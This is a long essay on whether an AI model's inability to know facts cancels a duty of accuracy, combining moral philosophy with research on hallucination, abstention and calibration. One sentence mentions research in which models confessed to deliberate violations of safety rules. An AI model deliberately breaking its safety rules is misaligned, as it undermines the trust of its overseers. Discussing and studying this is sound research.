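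People who lose an ability through no fault of their own are in a different position. Someone who misses an appointment because she is unconscious in hospital may say she is sorry, but Vranas takes this as an expression of regret, not an admission of wrongdoing. She may still have to explain what happened. When an obligation ends unfulfilled, a new obligation to make amends can arise, even if nobody violated the first one. A user who got a wrong date might likewise be owed a correction even though the assistant had violated no obligation.

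Wrenn says that Sue, who is paralysed in his example, still has her obligations but is excused for not meeting them. Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, says that people who are totally paralysed have no obligations, because they cannot act. Neither would blame Sue, so the disagreement doesn't affect how anyone should treat her. It matters more for someone who was counting on her, because only Wrenn's account lets that person say she failed in a duty.

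Addiction makes it harder to say what counts as an inability. Kleptomaniacs seem unable to stop stealing, yet they ought not to steal. Vranas answers that resisting the urge is extremely hard but within their ability, since they generally don't steal in front of a police officer. By the same test, a model that gives up a correct answer under pressure was able to stand by it.

Vranas also imagines a pyromaniac who cannot help setting fires whenever she smells a certain perfume. He says that during these fits she is like a malfunctioning robot, and the concept of obligation does not apply to her. His point is about people, and he does not argue that machines have no obligations. But the comparison shows how natural it is to treat a machine's failure as a breakdown rather than a violation.

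Another reply concerns feelings. People say that a man ought to feel grateful to the woman who saved his daughter's life, even if he hates her and cannot change that immediately. Vranas thinks this may mean that he should thank her and try to overcome his hatred, which resembles what Altschul says about Timmy and sleep. It may instead mean only that gratitude would be fitting. "Everyone ought to be happy" gives nobody an obligation, and "an assistant ought to know when tax returns are due" could be the same kind of sentence.

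Vranas claims only that these replies put the burden of proof on his opponents, not that they rule out every counterexample. His principle also allows people to be blamed for carelessness. In another of his cases, someone has every reason to believe that pressing a button at midnight will prevent a train crash, but forgets to press it. The button was broken, so she never had an objective obligation to press it, but she is still to blame for not doing so. Similarly, an assistant that doesn't bother to look for the filing date deserves much the same criticism even if the tax authority's website happened to be down.

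### Three senses of "ought"

Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, thinks both sides are right about some uses of "ought", and argues that the word depends on context, as "tall" does. Michael Jordan, at 1.98 metres, is tall for an ordinary person but not for a basketball player, so whether "Michael Jordan is tall" is true depends on the conversation. Bradley distinguishes three things that people do with "ought".

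When the professor says at 8:57 that the student should hand in her essay by 9, he may be expressing an ideal, in which case what he says is true. He cannot sensibly be offering her guidance, because he knows that she has no essay. He could be blaming her, since she went to the cinema. If she had spent the past month in a coma, he could still express the ideal, but blaming her would be inappropriate.

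Bradley makes this precise with a standard theory from linguistics. The people in a conversation treat some possible situations, or "worlds", as live, and a standard ranks these from better to worse. "Someone ought to do something" means that they do it in all the best live worlds. "Ought implies can" is true in a context if the person can bring about all the best live worlds. Changing which worlds are live can therefore change whether the principle holds.

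Bradley says the principle fails in the ideal sense, because speakers using that sense ignore people's limitations. In the deadline case, the best live worlds are those where the assistant gives the correct date, whether or not it can, so it ought to give that date.

The principle holds in the deliberative sense, which people use when they are deciding what to do or advising someone else. Bradley quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare, who imagines that a gale is driving him onto the French shore. If he cannot affect where he lands, it makes no sense to deliberate about whether to land in France. Similarly, an assistant that does not know the deadline cannot deliberately give the correct date. It can only choose among the available replies, such as its best guess with a warning.

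In the sense of "ought" that concerns praise and blame, it is not true that people ought to do what they cannot, unless they are to blame for being unable. An assistant that never learned the date and has no search tool is not to blame, so in this sense it is not true that it ought to have given the correct date. If it wasted its searches, and if assistants can be blamed at all, then it ought to have given the correct date even though it no longer could. Vranas would agree that the assistant was at fault for wasting its searches, but would deny that it was still obliged to give the correct date once they were gone.

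Bradley derives the exception for blame from a general principle about responsibility. If an action foreseeably causes an inability, and the inability foreseeably causes a failure, then whoever performed the action is responsible for both. In the student's case, the action was going to the cinema. When a provider leaves out a search tool and its assistant then gives wrong dates, the provider's action started the sequence, not the assistant's.

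Bradley's account explains why people find both "it ought to have told her the right date" and "it couldn't have known" convincing, but it is less clear that it supports a duty of accuracy. He assumes that "ought to" and "obligated to" mean the same thing, so he can say that the assistant has an obligation in the ideal sense. But Vranas could accept that the first sentence is true in the ideal sense and deny that it states an obligation, as he does for gratitude. If violating an obligation has to be more than a misfortune, Vranas seems to be right. A broken toaster also ought to toast in the ideal sense, so that sense doesn't distinguish the assistant from the toaster.

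Bradley's account also affects Feldman's examples, because it treats them as statements of ideals. People who say that teachers ought to explain things clearly are usually describing good teaching in general. But when the question is whether a particular teacher is to blame for badly teaching a subject that nobody taught her, her inability excuses her. Role obligations would then apply to people who cannot meet them only as ideals, the sense in which obligations are hardest to tell apart from standards of quality.

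Critics object that theories like Bradley's make real disagreements disappear. If the professor is blaming the student while she is asking for guidance, they are talking past each other. Bradley answers, in part, that people can disagree about which sense a conversation should use. Someone who says that Michael Jordan isn't tall because Sun Mingming is 2.45 metres tall may be trying to change the standard for "tall". Such disputes matter when somebody faces punishment. A woman who has been fined and a company that says its assistant could not have known may agree on all the facts, but she wants to discuss blame and the company wants to discuss what the assistant could have done.

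Bradley compares his proposal with two other ways of weakening the principle. Andrew Bassford suggests that "ought" implies "can or could have", which preserves the student's obligation because she could have written the essay. But this removes any obligation a person was never able to fulfil, including that of an incompetent teacher who could not have become a good one. Bradley thinks some of these obligations survive. Bassford's version would also remove the assistant's duty in the deadline case if it never had access to a search tool.

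Alex King distinguishes obligations that people have just because they are human from those they take on voluntarily, for example by making a promise. On her view, only the voluntary ones can remain when a person is unable to meet them. Bradley objects that someone watching a man drown can truly say "I ought to save him" even though sharks make a rescue impossible and she never took on a duty to rescue anyone. King's distinction is hard to apply to an assistant, which is not human and took on no obligations voluntarily. It fits a provider better, because a company chooses to offer answers about tax.

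### A duty that applies only to those who answer

Some obligations are conditional. Vranas imagines someone who promises that if she drinks, she will let a friend drive. If she drinks, she satisfies the obligation if she lets him drive and violates it if she doesn't. If she doesn't drink, Vranas says that she has avoided the obligation, neither satisfying nor violating it.

A principle that people must be able to satisfy their obligations would be too strong for conditional obligations. Someone can promise to shelter in the basement if a tornado hits the town. She doesn't control the weather, so she cannot ensure that a tornado hits and she shelters, but she can still take on the obligation. Vranas therefore proposes that "ought" implies "can obey", meaning that people have an obligation only while they can make sure that they do not violate it.

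The rule "if you answer, answer truly" has the same form as the promise about drinking:

- The assistant satisfies the rule if it answers and the answer is true.
- It violates the rule if it answers and the answer is false.
- It avoids the rule if it does not answer.

An assistant that does not know the filing date may be unable to satisfy this rule by answering, but it can always obey the rule by declining to answer. The rule is therefore compatible with Vranas's principle for every question, including those the assistant cannot answer correctly.

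Vranas's account differs slightly from Oliveira's wide-scope duty, which an assistant fulfils by declining to answer. For Vranas, an assistant that declines every question never violates its conditional obligation, but it never fulfils it either. He separates fulfilling an obligation from merely not violating it partly because an obligation whose condition never arises seems better described as "inoperative". An assistant therefore gets no credit for truthfulness merely by staying silent, though this distinction does not help users who want answers.

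The conditional rule is also stricter than it looks. On Altschul's account, a careful assistant misled by an outdated official page has violated no obligation. Under the conditional rule it has violated one, though with a very good excuse. An assistant can always obey that rule by declining to answer, so "ought implies can obey" gives no reason to think that the rule did not apply here. Anyone who finds this too harsh needs a weaker rule, such as one against answering without good evidence.

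The difficulty returns if the assistant also has a duty to answer. It can obey either that duty or the duty not to mislead, but when it doesn't know the date, it cannot be sure of obeying both. Vranas allows pro tanto obligations to conflict in this way, but denies that a person's obligations can conflict once all the reasons have been combined. The duty to answer might outweigh the duty not to mislead when a rough date is useful and the user can check it, but not when a wrong date would cost her a fine. Neither duty would require the assistant to produce a date it has no way of knowing.

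### What people say about impossible duties

The principle that "ought implies can" is supposed to follow from the meaning of "ought", so one might expect people not to say that someone ought to do what they know he can't. Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri tested this in eight experiments, reported in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015). Participants repeatedly said that people had moral obligations they were unable to fulfil, across different kinds of inability, both temporary and permanent. But inability strongly affected whom they blamed. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that ordinary morality rejects "ought implies can", though it may accept that blame implies "can".

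Vladimir Chituc and colleagues reported a somewhat different pattern in 2016. Most of their participants said that a man ought to keep a promise he was unable to keep, but only when the inability was his own fault. This is close to what Bradley's account predicts for the sense of "ought" that concerns blame. The obligations in Buckwalter and Turri's experiments seem closer to Bradley's ideal sense. The two sets of results are fairly consistent if participants understood the question differently.

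Vranas lists both studies among recent objections to the principle, but he replied to this kind of evidence in earlier work. The bride in Boston might well tell the bridegroom "But you ought to be here!" at 9:01, when nobody thinks he still has an obligation to arrive by 9. If he asks what he should do, she will say "Come back as soon as you can", not "Come back by 9". People evidently use "ought" to express blame or disappointment as well as to state obligations, so their agreement with an "ought" sentence does not show which they mean. Vranas also notes that people can overlook what follows from their own concepts, as they do with complicated logical inferences.

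If the principle is a truth about the concept of obligation, how competent speakers use the concept is some of the best evidence about it, so a defender cannot dismiss every unwelcome result as loose talk. Results are harder to dismiss when participants judge whether someone has an obligation, rather than only what someone ought to do. These results make it doubtful that the principle is part of what ordinary speakers mean by "obligation". But they cannot show whether anyone has an obligation they cannot meet, because ordinary moral judgments may be mistaken. Judgments about drowning children and broken promises also don't show what people would say about a language model.

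### Impossible duties in law

Law seems to offer clearer counterexamples, since a legislature can require whatever it likes. The legal philosopher Frederick Wilmot-Smith argues that legal obligations do not require ability. A reply, "Legal Obligation and Ability", rejects his arguments. Part of the dispute is whether a court is enforcing an impossible duty or deciding who should bear a loss when it makes someone pay for failing to do what he could not have done.

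Strict liability, which is liability without fault, is the obvious test. A driver may be liable for speeding even if his cruise control jammed and he couldn't switch it off. Vranas replies that a person can be liable for something without having been obliged to avoid it. The driver also could have left the cruise control off, and in a case of this kind the court held the driver liable for switching it on, not for failing to switch it off. Similarly, the assistant gave the woman the wrong filing date, but she could have telephoned the tax office, so her fine for filing late does not show that the law required something impossible of her.

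The case of the robbed debtor is harder for Vranas to explain. Lawyers would normally say that she owes interest because she broke her contract when she missed the payment. Vranas has to say that her obligation to pay by 9 ended when the thief took the money, and that the interest comes from a new obligation. This account is consistent, and she owes the bank the same amount either way. But people don't usually talk about debts this way, and someone who rejects the principle can simply say that she was obliged to pay and didn't.

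A legal requirement can also exist without being anyone's obligation. Vranas describes an accountant who is responsible for filing a company's tax return by 5 pm. At 4:55 the company's network crashes, and nobody can file the return in time. If "ought" implies "can", the accountant no longer has an obligation to file it by 5, but the regulation requiring it is still in force. Vranas argues that it could therefore remain obligatory that the return be filed, without being obligatory for anyone. He compares this to a fire code that requires every building to have an emergency exit but doesn't specify whether owners or builders must provide it, because the legislators couldn't agree. A building without an exit would still violate the code.

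Vranas holds that this impersonal kind of "ought" does not imply "can". On this view, someone could say that people who ask when their tax returns are due ought to get the right date, even if no assistant, company or official can guarantee it. Vranas thinks such a requirement can give people who are able to help a reason to do so. But a woman who got the wrong date could not use it to complain that anyone in particular had failed her, unless someone also had a duty to meet it.

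## What it means for a language model to be unable to be accurate

Vranas counts someone who has forgotten the combination to a safe as unable to open it, even if she could dial the right digits by luck. People speak more loosely when they say that an AI model "couldn't have known" something. The phrase may refer to any of five different situations, and in some of these the model could have given the right answer or at least avoided a wrong one.

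### What "cannot" covers

The simplest case of inability is a fact the model never learned. Suppose a small country's tax authority publishes its deadlines only in a leaflet that is missing from the training data. Without a search tool, the model can give them only by guessing, but it can still decline to answer if something in its processing reflects the gap. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), a sign that it did not know but answered anyway.

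A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it when asked a particular question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) describes a model that knows that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but cannot say which famous band played its first gig there. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text leading up to the fact and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that text, two of them in reverse, as in the Oasis example. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

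The test of recall was strict because a model had to get all four questions right most of the time, while the woman with the tax return needs only one answer. Still, the results show that a model that answers wrongly has often learned the fact. A model that gets her deadline wrong might have recalled it if it had reasoned first, so whether it was unable to answer depends partly on whether it had the chance to reason. It could also have declined to answer if failing to recall the date left it unsure.

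Earlier researchers had treated a question as beyond a model's knowledge unless the model answered it correctly every time. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) searched the public training data of Pythia, an older model, and found answers to 94.7% of the questions that failed this test. This does not prove that Pythia had stored the answers, since a model can train on a document and retain nothing from it. But it means that failing a question is poor evidence that a model never had the opportunity to learn the answer.

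Sometimes an assistant could find the fact with a search tool. If the deadline is on the tax authority's website and the assistant can search, it is able to give the right date, even if it fails to look. Without a search tool it is unable to, though another version of the same assistant might be able to. An assistant that has the tool must also judge when to use it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model that cannot tell when it is unsure will search for things it already knows and fail to search for things it doesn't. It will also have little basis for deciding what to do when a web page contradicts its training. With or without a search tool, an assistant can decline to answer, at least when it notices that it is unsure.

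The hardest case is a model that is wrong and has no sign of it. Suppose the country moved its tax deadline from 30 April to 31 March after the model's training ended. The model might then answer 30 April every time it is asked. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", and think that only giving models more knowledge can remove them. The model can produce the words "I don't know", just as the person at the safe can dial the right digits, but it cannot identify this question as one where it should. It might have learned that tax dates change and that its information is old, but that is a reason to add a warning to every tax deadline, including the many it gets right.

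Finally, there are questions that no system could answer. Kusuma and colleagues mention test sets with questions such as who will win the 2028 United States presidential election, or what Singapore's biggest volcano is called. Similarly, nobody can supply next year's filing date if parliament has not yet set it. But an assistant can accurately say that parliament has not set the date, or that Singapore has no volcanoes. It is unable to be accurate only if an accurate answer has to contain a date or a name. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates the chance that an answer is wrong from the chance that a question has no answer, and an assistant that declines should ideally tell the user which is the problem.

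### Facts that appear only once

Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. Several have tried to prove that models must hallucinate, but their proofs show less than some of the papers' titles suggest. If every possible model had to state falsehoods, the principle that "ought implies can" would rule out a duty never to state them, as well as a duty to answer every question correctly.

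Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that follow no pattern, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Someone who has not read such a fact cannot work it out. Their argument is about the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a fifth of the factual statements in the training text appear there exactly once.
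2. By a statistical rule due to Alan Turing, about a fifth of the statements in new text from the same source will then be ones the model has never seen. Likewise, if 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook are the only ones of their species, she should expect about one in five of the next birds to be a species new to her.
3. A model that predicts text well will therefore spend about a fifth of its output on statements it has never seen.
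4. Far more of the plausible unseen statements are false than true, and the model has no means of telling them apart. Almost all of that fifth will therefore be false.

In its simplest form, their result is that with at least 99% probability

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where M is the share of facts that appear once and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and there is a lot of training data. The bound then comes close to M for a perfectly calibrated model.

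The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala chose these conditions because they favour the model, and they expect more hallucination in practice. The proof also assumes that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. The result does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala note, for example, that most academic articles appear in several lists and bibliographies, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent titles. The same is true of a filing date that thousands of web pages repeat, but the result may apply to a filing date that affects only beekeepers in a small country.

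An assistant that reports its confidence accurately need not state falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if it produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in natural text. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it doesn't know may be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but it is miscalibrated in theirs because natural text contains far fewer such admissions. They say explicitly that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, since later training can reduce hallucination while making the model less calibrated.

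In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) found that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, because calibration matters only indirectly. The direct cause is "innovation", the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. A model that innovates will very probably hallucinate. A calibrated model innovates if much is missing from its data, but an uncalibrated one may too. Without an additional assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training data grow, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava prove a bound that does not weaken in this way, so more data alone does not help.

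The proof assumes, following Kalai and Vempala, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact, given the training data. This ignores the possibility of reasoning from known facts to new ones. For example, a model that had learned that returns are due four months after the tax year ends, and that the tax year ends on 31 December, could work out that the deadline is 30 April even if no document said so. The framework also defines a "fact" as anything the source of the training text could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it said something true that Wikipedia leaves out.

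### Why a model that may abstain escapes the bound

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to errors of other kinds, and to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They compare writing with judging. Suppose someone mixes valid statements with an equal number of random false ones, and a model has to sort them. A language model can do this by accepting a statement if the probability that it would write it is above a certain threshold, and rejecting it otherwise. If V is the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, the threshold is 1/|E|, and

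error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration at that threshold.

Both kinds of mistake in judging statements cause errors in writing. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives it more than the threshold probability and so will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives it too little probability. A calibrated model has to put the missing probability on other unlikely statements, nearly all of which are false because false statements far outnumber valid ones. The factor of two appears because each kind of mistake affects only half of the mixture of valid and false statements.

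Birthdays are a good example because each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining is at least about the share of training examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the data. If that share is 20% and there are a billion training examples, the correction terms in their theorem lower the bound by about one percentage point, so a calibrated model would give wrong birthdays at least 19% of the time. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is hardly any higher than the bound, so the bound cannot be raised much.

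This result allows the model to say "I don't know", but a model can still avoid the bound by saying so whenever it lacks an answer. A model fresh from pretraining says "I don't know" about as often as its training text does, which is rarely, because people mostly write about things they know. If it abstained whenever it lacked an answer, it would depart from the text, the δ in the formula would be large, and the bound would fall to zero or below. No theorem prevents this, and it conflicts only with the goal of imitating text, which developers can abandon in later training.

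Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no such later training. They say one could easily use a database and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates. It would answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It could not tell the woman with the tax return her deadline unless someone had put it in the database.

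"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also discusses errors that are not caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question contains all the information needed. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells the word out and counts one. V3's inability was real but specific to that model, since the same company had already built one that could count the letters.

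### Errors that no program can avoid

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model of any design can be free of hallucination. They treat a model as a computer program that answers every question, and the truth as a second program that gives the only correct answer to each. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, its answer to at least one question differs from the correct one.

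Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table that lists models down the side, including every stage of each model's training, and questions along the top. Each cell contains a model's answer to a question. The proof then defines f so that its answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, its answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model in the table is therefore wrong about at least one question. If f's answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models in the table, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The table can include all existing language models, since they run within limits that make them possible to list. Xu and colleagues then extend the result to any computable model by considering one model at a time.

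The proof defines the correct answers so that they differ from the models' outputs. One could similarly imagine a city that any given travel guide describes wrongly, but this would not show that the guide is wrong about Paris. The world's tax deadlines form a finite list that a very simple program could store, and the proof does not rule out a language model getting all of them right. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to real models because their formal world is part of the real one, but this shows only that a model used to solve every possible problem would fail at some of them.

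Some of the problems that language models cannot always solve correctly arise in practice. For example, a program may have to decide whether some of the numbers in a long list add up to a given total. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no existing language model can do this correctly for every list, because none of them runs for long enough. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem does not cover models that can consult outside sources such as databases.

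Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that this kind of inevitability cannot explain the problems people have with language models in practice. A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions that together make up only one in a million of those people ask.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura 2026) considers what remains of the argument when a system may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". Such a system can avoid all errors by always abstaining, so the question is how much it can answer without ever being wrong. If a set of mathematical axioms is rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, some statements can be proved from the axioms, some can be disproved, and some can be neither. Logicians showed long ago that no program that always gives one of the three answers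 can say "yes" to everything provable and "no" to everything disprovable, even if it is free to abstain on the rest. A program that always replies and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some questions that the axioms settle.

Imamura's result means that, in some areas of mathematics, a program cannot be both sound and complete, terms that Evans and colleagues borrow from logic. In principle, this obstacle disappears where a method exists for settling every question, as in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. But Xu and colleagues list that kind of arithmetic among the problems that existing models cannot always solve, because the time required grows too fast.

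### Supplying a true answer and not stating a false one

"Answer accurately" combines the duty to supply a true answer with the duty not to state a false one. A model can avoid stating falsehoods by not answering, and none of the proofs shows otherwise. If "ought implies can", the proofs cast doubt only on the duty to supply true answers, or on the combination of the two duties. The duty not to state falsehoods still holds, because it is one of Vranas's conditional obligations.

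A hypothetical example shows how the two duties differ. Suppose an assistant with no search tool receives 100 questions about deadlines. If it answers all of them, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its uncertainty estimates flag 30 of the 40 wrong answers and 5 of the 60 correct ones.

| | Answers everything | Abstains when in doubt | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| False answers | 40 | 10 | 0 |
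| Unanswered | 0 | 35 | 100 |
| Errors among answers given | 40% | 15% | – |

An assistant with a duty to supply true answers does best by answering everything. It then fails on 40 questions, compared with 45 if it abstains when in doubt and 100 if it says nothing. An assistant with a duty not to state falsehoods does best by saying nothing, which leads to no violations, compared with 10 if it abstains when in doubt and 40 if it answers everything. An assistant with only the first duty would therefore have a reason to guess whenever it was in doubt, and one with only the second would have a reason never to speak.

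The assistant can easily avoid the 30 errors it doubts by not stating a date as fact when it is unsure, although it would also lose five correct answers. If it states these 30 dates as fact anyway, it is hard to argue that it could not have done otherwise. These statements would also be good examples of what Evans and colleagues call negligent falsehoods.

With the information it has, the assistant cannot distinguish the other 10 errors from the 55 correct answers it gives with the same confidence. It could refuse some of these 65 questions at random, but to be sure of avoiding all 10 errors it would have to refuse all 65, which would leave it silent on all 100 questions. The assistant could have declined each of the 10, but it had no way to decline those 10 and still answer the other 55. A duty never to state a falsehood is therefore possible to keep in the sense that satisfies Vranas's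 principle, but an assistant can be certain of keeping it only by refusing every question, and then it would no longer serve as an assistant.

Whether an assistant should abstain depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose that everyone who gets a wrong date pays a fine, and everyone who gets no date has to telephone the tax office, which gives the right one. Abstaining on the 35 doubtful questions prevents 30 fines and causes 35 calls, which is worthwhile if a fine is slightly worse than a call. Abstaining on the other 65 prevents 10 fines and causes 65 calls, which is worthwhile only if a fine is at least six and a half times as bad as a call. A large fine might well be that bad, so an assistant can be right to refuse a whole class of questions that it would usually answer correctly.

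The economist Joshua Gans faced this choice when he helped design All Day TA, an assistant that answers students' questions from their professor's course material. It refuses questions that seem unrelated to the course, which reduces the number of false answers. Gans found that it could still make mistakes, often because the material itself was wrong or unclear. He concludes that the best rate of hallucination is above zero, because refusing more and more questions would eventually make the assistant useless.

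Yona and colleagues recommend a third option, which is to answer but express doubt. They point out that if a model is 60% sure of each answer in a group, refusing to give any of them throws away many correct answers, whereas answering with a warning keeps them and prompts the user to check. In the example above, only 5 of the 35 doubtful answers are correct. A date with a one-in-seven chance of being right is little use even with a warning, so the assistant could just as well refer the user to the tax office. A warning would be more useful on the other 65 answers. If the assistant says that it is about 85% sure of each, it is honest about the remaining errors even though it cannot identify them.

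### How well models detect their own errors

The example assumes that the assistant's doubt is fairly reliable, and early research offers some support for this. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer, but these predictions did not carry over well to new kinds of task. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a separate program to classify statements as true or false from a model's internal activity. It was right 71–83% of the time, depending on the model.

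A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to identify its errors. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. To avoid errors without giving up correct answers, a model needs discrimination, meaning that it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

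Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that most values for realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. One study reported an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. GPT-4 scored at most 0.79 on medical questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68–0.72 when writing biographies. The assistant with the 100 deadline questions scores about 0.83, near the top of the range.

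They also simulated a well-calibrated model that gave wrong answers 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it still lost about 28% of them, and the loss fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached 0.95 or more, far higher than any published method achieves on questions that depend on knowledge. In practice, therefore, a model can avoid many of its errors only by also withholding many correct answers.

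Yona and colleagues suspect that this limit is fundamental, because the model may not contain the information needed to separate true answers from false ones. They cite research in which models learned to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules but not to hallucinations. Their view is a conjecture, and the AUROC values they quote come from models that are now old. Other researchers think that models do represent the truth internally and that better methods will extract it. If they are right, some errors that now look like honest mistakes were detectable.

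A model can make fewer false statements by refusing more questions, without getting any better at recognising its errors. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate of wrong guesses, for example, does not by itself show that the model is better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, because it leaves so many questions unanswered. Yona and colleagues recommend comparing how many correct answers models can give at the same error rate.

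Yona and colleagues think it should be possible to make models express the doubt they have. This only requires a model's words to match its internal state. For example, a model should sound unsure about a date if it would probably give a different one when asked again. A model could then fulfill a duty to be honest about its doubt even when it cannot be accurate. But Yona and colleagues acknowledge that current models do this badly and tend to sound confident even when they are internally uncertain. Training a model to sound unsure may also teach it a superficial habit, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure.

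Research also suggests that models are overconfident. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a study by Barkan and colleagues in which every model they tested overestimated its own chances of completing tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that larger models are not necessarily better calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

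*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a test of a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, on 1,000 legal questions. The model was asked to choose the correct holding, the legal rule that a court decision establishes, from a list. In one version, it could abstain, and some questions had no correct option. Luna still chose a holding for 60% of those questions. Its average stated confidence in these wrong choices was 91%, so a user who took that confidence at face value would have had no warning of the errors.

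The confidence scores still contained some information. When the researchers counted every answer below 90% confidence as an abstention, Luna made far fewer wrong choices, roughly as few as when a separate decision model could veto its answers. Many of the errors were therefore detectable, but only by someone who knew that 89% confidence from Luna was a reason for doubt. Finding the right threshold requires a set of questions with known answers. A model has no such set during a conversation about tax, but the company testing it before release can compile one.

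## Who holds the duty: the model, its provider or neither

A provider can test a model before release and learn things about its errors that the model cannot detect while answering a question. If the assistant gives the woman with the tax return the wrong date, whether inability cancels a duty of accuracy may therefore depend on who had the duty. It is also possible that nobody did, in which case the wrong date shows only that the assistant is a poor product.

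### Accuracy as a standard of quality

Judith Jarvis Thomson's book *Normativity* (2008) offers good philosophical support for treating accuracy as a standard of quality, though it is not about AI. In a summary quoted by MIT News, the philosopher Richard Holton explains that a toaster that didn't toast would be defective, as would an umbrella that didn't keep you dry, and that more generally, things ought to do whatever keeps them from being defective. On this account, an assistant ought to give the right filing date whether or not it agreed to do so or understands what a deadline is.

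Nobody has to show that an assistant is able to be accurate, either. De Ridder (2006) points out in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* that a worn-out light bulb is still for providing light, although it no longer can. But he also thinks we need evidence that a normal example of a product can perform a function before we can justifiably say it has that function. A designer who tries to build a spacecraft from matchsticks does not produce a defective spacecraft, because matchsticks could never make one. This is a problem for theories that define an artefact's function as whatever its designer intended, which is roughly how Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant's function.

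No assistant so far can answer every question accurately, so by de Ridder's test, doing so is not any assistant's function. At most, an assistant's function is to accurately answer the kinds of question that normal assistants can. An assistant is therefore defective if it gets a widely published filing date wrong, but not if it cannot supply a date missing from every source it can reach. Standards of quality make some allowance for inability, but only for inability that assistants in general share. This allowance shrinks as models improve, so an error that was normal in 2023 may be a defect in 2026.

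The philosopher Maarten Franssen explains such judgements by what they imply for users. On his analysis, calling a drill malfunctioning means that someone who wants to make a hole has a reason not to use it. Similarly, if an assistant is bad at tax dates, someone who wants to avoid a fine has a reason to ask elsewhere. This is sensible, but users can seldom tell that an assistant is bad at tax dates until one of its mistakes has led to a fine.

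In *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, Vaesen (2006) rejects Jonathan Dancy's account of normativity, which Franssen starts from, because it applies only to people and their reasons. Vaesen thinks that "ought" statements about artefacts are about the artefacts themselves. They are not predictions, because someone who finds that she left her headlights on can think her car ought to start while fully expecting that it won't. They are not always criticisms of the manufacturer either. A car that won't start because it is old is malfunctioning, but nobody can build a car that lasts for ever, so the manufacturer may have done nothing wrong.

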